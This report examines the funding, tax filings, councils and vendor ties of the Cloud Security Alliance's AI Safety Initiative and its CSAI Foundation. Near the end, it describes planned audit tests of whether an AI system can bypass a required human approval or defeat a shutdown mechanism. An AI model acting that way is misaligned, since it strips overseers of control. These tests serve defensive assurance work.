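# How the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative is funded and governed

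## What the initiative is, who founded it and who advises it

The AI Safety Initiative is a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a US nonprofit that publishes guidance on computer security and sells memberships, training and event sponsorships. CSA launched the programme in December 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The programme's output includes research papers, a list of security controls for AI systems, a certification scheme for organisations and a certificate for individuals. In March 2026 CSA publicly launched a charity, the CSAI Foundation, to continue the work.

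Jim Reavis, who is still CSA's chief executive, started it in 2009 to promote good security practice in cloud computing, where companies run their software and keep their data on another company's machines. Volunteer working groups draft its guidance with help from staff. Reavis said in April 2026 that CSA had more than 250,000 individual members and over 500 corporate members, which pay an annual fee for a package of benefits.

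CSA and the CSAI Foundation have different tax statuses in the US. CSA is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines a business league as an association of people with a common business interest that exists to promote that interest and does not run an ordinary for-profit business. Trade associations are the usual example. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, a league needs meaningful support from its members, and none of its net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual. The CSAI Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3), so it must serve the public, and donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

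The difference matters when judging the role of vendors, meaning companies that sell AI, cloud or security products the guidance may affect. It is normal for vendors to take part in the work of a business league, which exists to serve an industry, but a charity doing the same work has a duty to the public, so its ties to vendors deserve closer scrutiny.

### What the initiative produces

The central document is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a list of security and governance requirements for AI systems that CSA introduced in 2025. The requirements include protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and defending against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The July 2026 version has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It includes guidelines for five kinds of organisation,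 among them the company that builds a model, the company that builds an application on it and the customer who uses the result. Each control has an entry for who owns it. This is one place where a vendor's commercial interest could influence the drafting, because the model's developer does not have to meet a duty that the matrix assigns to the customer.

STAR for AI is the assurance programme built on the matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it on 23 October 2025 with two levels. At Level 1, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its own AI service and publishes the answers in CSA's public registry, with no outside audit. It can add an automated check, which CSA calls Valid-AI-ted. Level 2 uses outside assessors. Organisations can now reach this level by extending an audit they already undergo, such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing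 AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

Individuals can earn the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate (TAISE), which CSA developed with Northeastern University and released on 22 October 2025. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) lists the price of the training and exam as $795. Candidates complete ten modules and then take an open-book, unsupervised online test of 60 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80%. The initiative had also produced more than 30 research papers by March 2026.

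CSA encourages buyers to use STAR for AI listings when they choose AI suppliers and check the risks those suppliers bring. A purchasing team that does so relies on the matrix to include the right questions. The team can read the answers in the registry, but it is unlikely to notice if a demanding requirement was dropped during drafting, so the initiative's independence matters even to buyers who take no part in it.

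Some of the founding companies are also among those assessed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in November 2025 that Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer-service software company, were the first two organisations to reach Level 2. Anthropic has also submitted an entry to the registry, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). Level 2 at that time required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body, so Microsoft's result did not depend on CSA's judgement alone. However, an outside auditor only checks whether a company meets a given set of controls and does not decide what those controls should be.

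### From CSA programme to charity

The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the initiative on 12 December 2023. Four working groups had already begun to meet, covering technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities. CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, the most for any initiative in its history. They included experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, endorsed the project. CSA used the phrase "in partnership with" only for the five companies and described CISA as part of the wider coalition.

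The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) publicly launched the CSAI Foundation on 23 March 2026, calling it the "next evolution" of the initiative. The charity already existed by then. *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership*, a Cloud Security Alliance fundraising page from around the time of the TAISE release, described gifts made through "CSA's 501(c)(3) AI Foundation" as tax-deductible.

Reavis (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, wrote that CSA set up a separate body because of the spread of AI agents, systems that take actions with little human involvement. He argued that guidance alone was no longer enough and that CSA needed to start operating the systems that let people trust such agents. CSA has been inconsistent about how separate the body is. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Overview* (2026) describes it as an "independent, public-interest organization", while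 Reavis (2026), in a second post also titled *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, calls it "the 501(c)3 arm" of CSA. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the tax filings are a better guide to who controls the foundation.

The division of work is also unclear. The foundation nominally took on nearly everything. Its six original programmes included assurance, which covers STAR for AI, and education, which covers TAISE. The most ambitious of its own new projects is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, which extends the matrix to cases such as loss of human oversight and is due to run from June 2026 to December 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports the annex. The foundation also received one technical specification for controlling agents from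 Vanta, a CSA corporate member, and CSA agreed with the founder of MassiveScale.AI to transfer stewardship of another. A seventh programme, on recovering data and systems, followed in August with the security company Rubrik.

Yet CSA kept publishing the core documents. It released the July 2026 version of the matrix under its own name, months after the foundation's launch, and credited one of its working groups. In November 2026 the CSAI Foundation was still filling the research section of its website with material from CSA's library. CSA sold TAISE through its own training site when the certificate came out, and it did not mention any change in who receives that income when it announced the foundation's launch.

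On 29 April 2026 CSA announced that it had become an authorised issuer of CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws, and that it would begin with flaws in its own tools. But on the same day Reavis wrote that the foundation held this status and could issue numbers for AI-specific flaws. The two accounts differ, and the press release is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

CSA did not mention transferring ownership of the matrix, the registry or the certificate in any of these announcements. Most likely, the foundation runs programmes and raises charitable money for them, while CSA continues to publish much of what those programmes use.

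### What the founding partners contributed

Three of the five founding partners publicly endorsed the 2023 launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said the company looked forward to "lending our expertise" to guidelines for the wider industry. Matt Knight of OpenAI welcomed new security frameworks. Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud, tied the project to Google's Secure AI Framework. This suggests one reason a vendor might take part, since a company that has already published a framework gains if the industry's guidance resembles it. The announcement had no statement from Amazon or Microsoft.

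CSA disclosed no payment from any of the five companies in connection with the launch, and it did not mention giving them a vote, a veto or a right to appoint anyone. SecurityWeek's *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence* reported that the companies had "signed on" but gave no terms, and the phrase alone is not evidence of a contract. The same article quoted CSA's hope for "a healthy degree of industry self-regulation", so CSA openly intended vendors to be involved.

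The lack of any mention of money is only weak evidence that the founding partners paid nothing. Press releases rarely give financial terms, and a company can also pay CSA as a member or an event sponsor. The partners' recorded contributions are endorsements, offers of expertise and seats on a council. Their public role had also shrunk by March 2026. CSA named none of the five as a backer when it announced the foundation, and the vendor that provided a supporting statement was Cloudflare, a network and security company.

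### The Executive Leadership Council

The council seats are the most concrete sign of the founding companies' influence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page listed 12 members of the Executive Leadership Council at the start of June 2026:

| Member | Affiliation or role as listed |
|---|---|
| Vijay Bolina | Google DeepMind |
| Phil Venables | Google Cloud |
| Jason Clinton | Anthropic |
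| Nick Hamilton | OpenAI |
| Anish Karmarkar | AWS (Amazon's cloud business) |
| Yonatan Zunger | Microsoft |
| Nicolas Chaillan | AskSage |
| Christine Lai | CISA |
| Tony Sager | Center for Internet Security |
| Caleb Sima | Chair of the initiative |
| Kathleen Moriarty | None given |
| Vitaliy Panych | None given |

Six of the 12 appear under the founding companies, with two from Google and one from each of the others. But CSA still listed Venables under Google more than two months after its March 2026 announcement, in which it described him as the former security chief of Google Cloud and a partner at Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm. Without him, the founding companies have five seats, one each. Entries for observers were also out of date. CSA listed Paul Kurtz as an adviser at Splunk, a software company, above a biography that still described him as running a different firm.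 The roster is therefore better evidence of whom CSA invited than of who was attending in 2026.

Either way, the founding companies are the largest group. The few outside organizations include CISA, a government agency, and the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes its own security benchmarks. Sima, the chair, has co-founded two security companies, and CSA lists him among its executive management. No one on the roster is listed under an ordinary business that buys AI, a university or a consumer group. Buyers of that kind appear only among the nine observers, who include executives listed under the student lender Sallie Mae and the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Six of the other observers are CSA staff.

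The council's powers are much less clear. CSA wrote that it was "leading our strategic direction" and creating a "north star" for AI best practices. The first phrase suggests real authority, but CSA attached no rules on how members are chosen, how long they serve, whether they vote or whether staff must follow their advice. None of the 12 members appeared on the board of directors in CSA's July 2026 listing, *Board And Executive Management*. This evidence suggests that their influence comes from persuasion and access. That can still matter a good deal when the advisers have built the systems in question and the volunteers drafting the guidance have not.

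By November 2026 the foundation's website listed an Executive Advisory Committee in place of the council. Its one-line description mentions frontier AI labs, cloud providers, government and independent experts, but no powers. "Advisory" suggests a more modest role than "leadership", which fits the absence of any published decision-making rights. CSA did not explain whether the members' role had changed.

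### The Non-Profit Leadership Council

CSA created other councils to balance the views of the large AI companies. One is open to all corporate members. Another, the Non-Profit Leadership Council, comes closest to an outside check, since its stated role is "overseeing" the initiative's activities with a broader perspective from external organisations. CSA's *AI Safety Initiative Non-Profit Leadership Council* page names two co-chairs. Tima Soni heads the cybersecurity division of the United Nations International Computing Centre, which provides technology services to UN bodies. Mark Orsi is chief executive of the Global Resilience Federation, a nonprofit that helps organisations share information about security threats.

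Neither co-chair works for a vendor, which counts in the council's favour. But CSA names no other members there, and it does not say what the council reviews, how often it meets or what happens if it objects. Oversight normally includes at least a right to see documents and a body that has to respond.

Soni's seat on CSA's board weakens the claim to an external perspective. She joined the board in April 2023 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023), about eight months before the initiative began, so one of the two people leading the outside review shares legal responsibility for the organisation under review. This does not make her a poor choice, and staff may well listen to a director more readily than to a stranger.

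## What the tax filings show about money and control

CSA's tax returns are firmer evidence about money and control than its council rosters. Most US tax-exempt organisations must file Form 990 each year, a public return with figures for income, spending and pay and answers to standard governance questions. Reavis signed CSA's return for 2024 on 5 November 2025. In June 2026 it was still the latest one on the *Cloud Security Alliance* page of Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit returns. Siviq's totals for 2021 to 2023 match those on the *Cloud Security Alliance* page that ProPublica, a news organisation, compiles from IRS data.

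The 2024 return covers the AI Safety Initiative's first full year. CSA introduced the AI Controls Matrix, STAR for AI and the TAISE certificate in 2025, so any income from them would appear in later returns.

### Income in 2024

CSA reported revenue of $8,810,319 for the year:

| Source | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | $4,517,929 | 51% |
| Event sponsorship | $2,419,003 | 27% |
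| Certification and training | $897,057 | 10% |
| Direct platform purchases | $834,219 | 9% |
| Research | $76,740 | 1% |
| Investments and other income | $65,371 | 1% |

Members and event sponsors supplied 79% of the total. The two groups overlap, since CSA says in the return that its members sponsor its events. CSA does not define "direct platform purchases", but they are probably online sales of courses and exams. In a separate breakdown by programme, CSA reported $1,731,276 of income from its cloud security certificate, exactly the sum of the training and platform lines.

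CSA reported no gifts or grants that year. Nearly all its money came from sales to organisations and people.

The return does not list fees by company, so it does not show whether Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI paid CSA anything in the year after the launch, or how much of the membership income came from vendors rather than their customers. The typical payment was probably modest. Dividing the 2024 membership income by the roughly 500 corporate members that Reavis counted in 2026 gives an average of about $9,000, though a few members could have paid far more.

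### Deficits and prepaid fees

CSA has spent more than it earned in two of the last four years on record:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7,501,153 | $7,243,978 | $257,175 | −$111,747 |
| 2022 | $8,372,496 | $10,217,476 | −$1,844,980 | −$2,031,392 |
| 2023 | $9,369,256 | $8,510,821 | $858,435 | −$1,079,863 |
| 2024 | $8,810,319 | $9,502,227 | −$691,908 | −$1,654,043 |

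Revenue grew by 17% between 2021 and 2024 while expenses grew by 31%, and CSA lost about $1.4 million over the four years. Almost all of the 2023 surplus came from $855,580 that CSA labelled only as "other revenue", according to Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance* page for that year. Programme income rose by 4% in 2024, so the new deficit came from higher spending. Staff pay and benefits made up almost two thirds of the spending increase.

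CSA's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) were negative $1,654,043 at the end of 2024. Siviq calculates that its ratio of liabilities to assets is higher than that of 99% of business leagues of similar size. CSA is probably further from insolvency than this makes it look, because about two thirds of its liabilities, $2,911,317, are deferred revenue, meaning fees it has received for services it hasn't yet delivered. If a company pays for a year's membership in October, for example, CSA still owes it nine months of benefits in January. CSA settles this kind of debt mostly by delivering the service. Its assets exceed its other liabilities by about $1.26 million.

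Delivering those services still costs money. CSA held about $2.1 million in cash and listed investments at the end of 2024, less than its deferred revenue, so it had probably already spent some of the prepaid fees. Its net assets have been negative at the end of every year since 2010 except 2014. With so little in reserve, CSA needs its members and sponsors to keep renewing, which gives them some influence as a group even if none of them ever asks for a change to the guidance.

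### How CSA pays for research

Research is where CSA reports its guidance, and it earns almost nothing directly. The return has income and expense figures for four programmes:

| Programme | Income | Expenses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | $4,517,929 | $2,580,708 | $1,937,221 |
| Events | $2,419,003 | $1,935,274 | $483,729 |
| Cloud security certificate | $1,731,276 | $1,135,179 | $596,097 |
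| Research publications | $76,740 | $3,851,066 | −$3,774,326 |

The reported research expense is probably too high. The four programme expense figures add up to $9,502,227, which is CSA's total spending for the year. Elsewhere in the return, CSA divides that total into $6,925,174 for programmes and $2,577,053 for management, so the four figures must include management costs. Those costs are most likely in the research figure, because CSA entered it in the form's catch-all category for other programmes. Without them, the research expense would be about $1.27 million.

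Cloud Security Alliance's earlier *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, for 2019, supports this reading. Its programme figures excluded management costs, and research came to $1,430,568. The reading is still an inference, and CSA may have spread the management costs across all four programmes. If it did so in proportion to their size, research cost about $2.8 million.

Other income pays for most of the research on any of these figures. The $76,740 covers 6% of the lowest estimate and 2% of the reported amount. The rest most likely comes from membership, which had by far the largest surplus. This is also an inference, because the return does not show whether money from one programme funds another.

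Research income may once have covered more of CSA's research costs. In 2019 CSA reported $789,238 of research income, more than half of what it spent on research that year. But the comparison is unreliable because CSA has not used its categories consistently. Its 2023 return lists research income as $723,146 in one place and $146,305 in another, with the same overall total in both. A change in bookkeeping could explain much of the apparent fall.

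If the 2024 figure is right, few companies were paying CSA for particular pieces of research, which lowers the risk of a vendor buying a favourable paper. The research budget depends instead on members and sponsors in general. CSA's staff presumably know that some of them could leave if the guidance became costly to follow.

CSA did not break down its research spending by subject, so the cost of the AI Safety Initiative is unknown. The spending figures also leave out a large part of the effort, because volunteers draft CSA's guidance. CSA reported zero volunteers, although the form accepts an estimate. The accounts also omit the working hours that vendors let their employees spend on CSA documents.

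### Who controls the board

CSA's board has ten voting directors. On its 2024 return, CSA answered no to three questions about outside control: whether it has members or stockholders, whether they can elect or appoint any directors, and whether any of the board's decisions need their approval. The same questions appear on the same lines of its 2019 return.

CSA has more than 500 corporate members but told the IRS that it has no members, presumably because it took the question to mean people with legal rights in the organisation. Its corporate members are closer to subscribers. They pay for membership but cannot vote on who sits on the board or block its decisions.

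No outside group elects CSA's directors, so its biggest customers cannot take it over by outvoting others. But buyers of AI, or members unhappy with the influence of vendors, also have no formal way to replace the directors. CSA did not describe in the return how it selects them, but the board most likely fills its own vacancies. Turnover has been slow. Four of the ten directors, including Reavis and the chairman, David Cullinane, were already on the board in 2013, according to ProPublica.

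Most directors also spend little time on CSA. The return lists an average of one hour a week for eight of them, ten for Cullinane and 50 for Reavis, who is also chief executive. In those hours the board can approve a budget and appoint a chief executive, but it probably leaves the content of guidance to staff and working groups.

### What "independent" means on the form

CSA reported nine of its ten directors as independent. The exception is presumably Reavis, whom it paid $425,070 in 2024. "Independent" has a narrower meaning here than having no stake in the industry. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI*, organisations must apply the agency's own four-part definition, which can differ from the definitions in state law or in their own conflict-of-interest policies.

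One test of a director's independence is that the organisation does not pay the director as an officer or employee, according to the accountants' guide *On Form 990, Part VI*. Another, in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, is that neither the director nor a family member took part in certain transactions with the organisation that year, such as a loan. Both tests concern dealings with CSA itself, so a director who works full-time for a security vendor can pass them.

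The salary a vendor pays a director would not normally appear in the return either. Under the IRS instructions, an organisation does not report a volunteer director's regular pay from an unrelated company unless the company treats that pay as a charitable contribution to the organisation.

CSA has linked three of the nine to companies that sell security or compliance products and services. Valerie Abend leads a security practice at the consulting firm Accenture, according to CSA's board page in July 2026. CSA identified Paul Kurtz as an adviser at Splunk in its June 2026 list of council observers. Larry Whiteside Jr. was chief information security officer of RegScale, a compliance-software company, when he joined the board in April 2023.

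Others come from organisations that mainly buy security products. CSA lists Alan Boehme as chief technology officer of Procter & Gamble. Cheri McGuire held the same position at SWIFT, the messaging network for banks, when CSA announced her appointment in 2023, and Soni works for the UN's computing centre. Some of these affiliations may be out of date, but none of the six was listed under a founding partner, so the five companies appear to have much less presence on the board than on the Executive Leadership Council.

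### Conflicts of interest and a director's lease

CSA reported that it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and regularly monitors and enforces compliance. Directors must sign an acknowledgement of the policy every year, and CSA provides a copy on written request. These answers concern directors, officers and key employees, so they don't show how CSA handles conflicts among the volunteers who draft guidance. According to the return, a board committee sets the executive director's pay. An independent accountant audits CSA's accounts, but no committee oversees the audit.

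CSA's 2024 return lists one transaction with an insider, a $57,707 lease with an unnamed person described as a director. The amount equals about a quarter of what CSA spent on premises that year. CSA also ticked a box indicating that the deal involved sharing its revenue, but didn't explain why. Revenue sharing would be unusual for a lease, and the tick may be a mistake.

The lease may affect the count of independent directors, because a director with a reportable transaction of this kind is not independent under the IRS test. If the other party to the lease is Reavis, the count of nine still holds, since his salary already disqualifies him. It also holds if the other party is Troy Leach, a CSA employee with the title of director whom the return does not mark as a board member. If it is one of the nine, CSA should have reported eight. The amount is small compared with CSA's budget and has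 no evident connection to AI guidance, so the lease matters mainly as a reminder that CSA supplies these answers itself.

### CSA's ties to the foundation

In the same return, CSA described its links with the charity that now carries on the initiative's work. The return uses the charity's earlier name, the Cloud Security Alliance AI Foundation. Three of CSA's ten directors also sit on the charity's board. The two bodies have separate accounts and governance policies, but they share staff and overheads. They divide these costs using a study of how employees spend their time and a cost-sharing agreement, which they review every year.

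CSA did not name the three shared directors or give the size of the foundation's board. Three people would be a majority on a board of five but not on a board of seven. Other answers in the return do not settle who controls the foundation. CSA said that it had a related organisation, a category that includes bodies controlled by the same people, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024). But it gave the same answer in 2019 because of its sister organisations in Europe and Asia. It also said that it had no "controlled entity", a term with a specific definition in tax law. This fits the claim that the foundation is legally separate, but does not rule out strong practical influence.

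The cost-sharing agreement may matter as much as the shared directors. When the foundation uses CSA's employees, tax-deductible gifts can end up paying part of a trade association's wages. This is legitimate if the foundation pays only for time spent on its own work. If it pays more than that, its donors subsidise CSA, and if it pays less, CSA's members subsidise the foundation. The return does not include the agreement's terms or the amounts, so outsiders cannot check the split.

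The filings show little sign that money had moved between CSA and the foundation by the end of 2024. CSA reported no grants to other organisations, and none of the directors or highly paid employees listed in its return had reportable pay from a related body. CSA owed $339,603 to "related parties", but probably not to the foundation. The sum equals CSA's spending on certification in East Asia and the Pacific, and the 2019 return records a matching amount for that region against CSA's sister organisation in Singapore.

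The foundation's own finances are still unknown. *Cloud Security Alliance AI Foundation*, a republished IRS listing, dates the foundation's tax ruling to July 2024, about 20 months before the Cloud Security Alliance presented it as a "new" nonprofit in March 2026. The listing has zeros for income and assets but no tax period, which probably means the IRS had not yet recorded a return, so the zeros are not evidence that the foundation had no money. The foundation shares its address in Bellingham, Washington, with one of the Cloud Security Alliance's two US offices.

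The foundation has its own legal status and accounts, which supports CSA's description of it as independent. But it shares directors, staff and an address with CSA, which fits better with Reavis's description of it as an arm of CSA and makes it hard to regard as an outside check on CSA.

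## What corporate members, sponsors and donors pay for

Membership fees supplied about half of CSA's income in 2024, and event sponsors another quarter. In return, CSA's sales documents list publicity, services such as training, access to its experts and unpublished work, and influence over the guidance. Trade associations commonly sell publicity, services and access. Influence matters most for the initiative's independence, but the sales documents are weak evidence of actual influence, because CSA has a reason to exaggerate the importance of a seat or a council.

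### Corporate membership

CSA's newest offer, called Frontier Ready, is for companies preparing for the effects of advanced AI on security. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* (2026), a company pays $9,000 a year for these benefits:

| Kind of benefit | What the member gets |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Logo placement, a public listing and promotion through CSA's channels |
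| Services | 12 training licences, discounted team training, a one-hour onboarding session, free Valid-AI-ted submissions, and cheaper licences for the AI Controls Matrix and CSA's older list of cloud controls |
| Access | Four hours a year with an analyst, answers to written questions within five business days, monthly briefings, some research before publication, and eligibility for CSA's programmes for auditors, consultants and suppliers |
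| Influence | Working group participation and "a seat where the standards get set" |

The training alone could justify the membership fee for a company with a dozen people to train. The TAISE course and exam cost $795, so 12 licences would be worth $9,540 if each one covers the full package.

The seat "where the standards get set" is harder to value. It probably means the same participation that unpaid volunteers have, since people can join CSA's working groups without paying and the agreement does not mention a vote or veto for members. A single member also has little financial leverage, because one fee is about 0.1% of CSA's 2024 revenue.

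Some benefits are most useful to companies that make money from CSA's guidance. Only members can join CSA's STAR Auditor programme and its programmes for consultants and cloud providers, according to CSA's *Unlock Strategic Benefits with CSA Corporate Membership*. The discounted licences for the matrix are presumably for companies that build it into their products or services. These companies gain when more organisations adopt the matrix, but that doesn't necessarily give them a reason to want it to be lenient.

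The same page lists the standard membership at $10,000 a year, with discounts for startups. This membership includes "lead generation", meaning help finding potential customers. CSA does not explain why Frontier Ready costs less.

The price has barely changed since CSA's first year. Its first prospectus (Cloud Security Alliance, 2009) also set the fee at $10,000, which was worth considerably more then. That fee bought vendors a seat on a "solution provider advisory council", through which they could guide CSA's strategic initiatives. CSA also put members' names on its published research, and a member could propose a project to appear under both organisations' brands, sometimes for an extra fee. The 2026 agreement offers members much more training and expert advice but describes their influence more vaguely.

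In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added three higher membership tiers, called Accelerated, Premier and Elite. CSA's analysts assess a member's security, agree on goals with its staff and review progress against them. Premier and Elite members get monthly reviews and can work on several plans at once. *CSA Enterprise Membership* says these tiers are for organisations that use a lot of cloud and AI systems, and companies have to ask for the price. CSA doesn't mention a council seat or a role in drafting.

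These tiers create a different kind of conflict of interest, because CSA writes the frameworks and now also sells help with following them. It can earn more if they are hard to follow without an adviser. But this work could also improve the guidance, because analysts who help members apply a control will quickly find out if it doesn't work.

### The AI Safety Ambassador programme

CSA has been more explicit about selling influence over its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA AI Safety Ambassador Program* (2024) presented the programme as a way for a company to show leadership in security products and align its brand with CSA. The programme has two paid tiers, both open only to existing corporate members. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Become an AI Safety Ambassador*, the cost depends on the level of engagement and any customisation, but CSA gives no prices.

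The lower tier, AI Corporate Membership, includes a seat on the Corporate Member Leadership Council, priority in CSA's AI safety campaigns, and executive briefings. In its *CSA AI Corporate Membership Overview* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance also promised members the chance to "influence AI safety initiatives" and drive research. TrojAI, which sells software for testing AI models and protecting them from attack, was an early buyer. When TrojAI (2025) announced that it had joined, Reavis welcomed its expertise "as we shape the future of AI security".

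Premier Ambassadors, the higher tier, also get a seat on the council. CSA offers them speaking slots at some of its events, promotes their blogs and videos, and features their logo and a company description in its AI research publications. Readers using these publications to decide what to buy see the vendor's name, and some may assume that CSA has vetted the company, although the logo does not show that the company changed the text.

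CSA encourages that impression. It announced the first five Premier Ambassadors in March 2025: Airia, Deloitte, Endor Labs, Microsoft and Reco. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said that joining showed the companies' commitment to leading AI safety practices, and Reavis said they were "setting the gold standard" for responsible AI. But the only conditions CSA mentions on the sign-up page are payment and corporate membership, so the title is better evidence that a company paid for it than that the company follows good practices.

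Microsoft's place in the group is the clearest public sign that any of the five founding partners has paid CSA, although CSA could have waived the fee. Microsoft has also advised the initiative through Yonatan Zunger's council seat, probably paid to promote itself through the initiative, and reached Level 2 of STAR for AI. These roles can therefore overlap closely, though none of this shows that Microsoft received favourable treatment.

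On the sign-up page, CSA also reused statements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, made when the initiative launched. They endorsed the initiative about a year before CSA began offering the paid tiers, so their statements are not endorsements of the Ambassador programme.

In November 2026, CSA was still inviting companies to become Premier Ambassadors by writing to its sales address. The invitation appears on its *AI Safety Working Group* page, where volunteers can also sign up to help with research.

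### The Corporate Member Leadership Council

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council* describes the council as open to all corporate members. If so, paying for the Ambassador programme gives a company no extra right to a seat, even though the seat sounds like the most substantial benefit of both Ambassador tiers. CSA may instead reserve places for Ambassadors and let other members apply, but it has not published any rules about this.

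The council's stated duties are also hard to combine, because a body that promotes a programme is poorly placed to criticise it. CSA asks the council to provide "oversight" of CSA's AI activities, help shape strategy with the executive committee, and help promote the initiative. Many of the companies entitled to join also sell products that the guidance affects, and some of them pay CSA for publicity. The council could still give useful industry advice, but it would not be an independent check on the initiative.

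It is unclear whether the council still meets. The Cloud Security Alliance listed it with the initiative's other councils at the start of June 2026. By November, the CSAI Foundation's *Advancing the frontier of AI security & safety* listed the Executive Advisory Committee, the Premier Ambassadors and the Non-Profit Leadership Council, but not the Corporate Member Leadership Council. CSA's page for the council was still online late that month, but it gave no members' names or meeting dates. The council may have become inactive when the foundation took over, in which case the seat CSA promises Ambassadors on its sign-up page has little value.

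### Who funds the CSAI Foundation

When CSA launched the CSAI Foundation in March 2026, it invited organisations to become "founding sponsors" and "contributing members". By August, the foundation's website listed four Vanguard members, which it described as "organizations underwriting the mission". Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler are security vendors, and Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder.

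CSA has not disclosed how much any of the four gave or for how long, and no figures appear to be public elsewhere. CSA's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) does not mention voting rights, board seats or any conditions on the money. The foundation's tax returns should eventually show its total contributions, but they may not show who gave what, because most US charities can keep donors' names out of the public version.

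The vendors openly wanted a role in the guidance. Dhawal Sharma of Zscaler said the company was bringing its "zero trust perspective" to standards for governing AI agents. Zscaler sells products based on zero trust, an approach to security in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. Qualys, which sells tools for managing cyber risk, worked with the foundation on a paper about handling software vulnerabilities.

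Zscaler's relationship with CSA is much older than the foundation. Zscaler's founder, Jay Chaudhry, took part in the meetings that set up CSA and provided some of its first money. In Zscaler's *CSA’s mission*, Reavis names the company as one of a select few without which CSA "would likely not exist today". This history makes Zscaler more than an ordinary new donor, though Reavis's gratitude is not evidence of control.

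Companies can also contribute finished work. The Cloud Security Alliance says the people who created the two agent specifications from Vanta and MassiveScale.AI will continue to lead their development. This makes sense because they know the documents best, but it also means the handover may not change the content much.

### Rubrik and the AI Resilience Center of Excellence

Rubrik has the most visible role of the three vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the AI Resilience Center of Excellence as part of the foundation on 3 August 2026, with Rubrik as its "Lead Founding Partner". The foundation also calls Rubrik the centre's "lead benefactor". RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference and now has Easterly as its chief executive, is also a sponsor.

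The centre helps organisations protect, monitor, contain and recover their data and systems when AI agents fail or come under attack. Rubrik sells products for almost the same tasks. It describes its Security Cloud as securing, monitoring and recovering data and computing workloads. Its Agent Cloud monitors what AI agents do, enforces limits on them in real time and undoes their mistakes. Only containment has no direct match in Rubrik's wording, though real-time limits on agents come close.

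The overlap matters because the centre plans to publish more than general advice. According to the CSAI Foundation's *AI Resilience Center of Excellence*, its plans include:

- a reference architecture, or model design, for systems that can recover from failures by AI agents
- maturity models and metrics for security teams
- briefings for company boards on why resilience matters and what to ask about it

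If the reference architecture includes a tool that reverses an agent's actions, for example, every company that follows the design will need to buy or build one, and Rubrik already sells one. The recommendation could be good advice and still help Rubrik more than a company whose products prevent agent failures.

CSA says Rubrik will help "inform and guide" the centre's research and governance. The company is contributing threat research, executives' time and telemetry, the data its products collect while customers use them. The telemetry could be useful because few outsiders can see how often AI agents destroy data or how long recovery takes. But it comes from organisations that chose to buy Rubrik's products, and outside researchers may not be able to check it.

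CSA calls the centre vendor-neutral. The main safeguard of that neutrality is an advisory committee of senior security, technology and data executives from working organisations, who set priorities and test the guidance against their own systems. CSA says this will keep the work close to real operations and away from "vendor theory". People who run these systems are well placed to spot a recommendation that mainly helps a supplier. But CSA was still seeking candidates when it launched the centre, and it has not said whether the committee can overrule Rubrik or block a publication. The Vanguard members also help shape and write the centre's planned work, so vendors are involved well before the committee reviews a draft.

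### Coefficient Giving and the Catastrophic Risk Annex

The main project Coefficient Giving funds at the foundation is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a planned extension of the AI Controls Matrix. In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance argued that many existing controls are too abstract to test, too static to capture how a running system behaves, or too narrow to cover failures across many systems. The annex will identify the controls in the matrix that already apply, add new ones where there are gaps, and define the evidence an auditor should ask for. For instance, an auditor might test whether an AI system can bypass a required human approval, or whether a shutdown mechanism works under pressure.

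CSA scheduled the project in four phases:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Turn risk scenarios into written controls |
| October to December 2026 | Develop tests for the controls |
| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI developers, cloud providers and other companies |
| July to December 2027 | Publish results and add entries to the STAR for AI registry |

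The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* names Coefficient Giving as the project's "Founding Benefactor" and describes the research as independent and non-commercial. There is a strong case for this kind of funding because few companies would pay for controls that might make their AI systems more expensive to release, and the possible harm would fall largely on people who never bought those systems.

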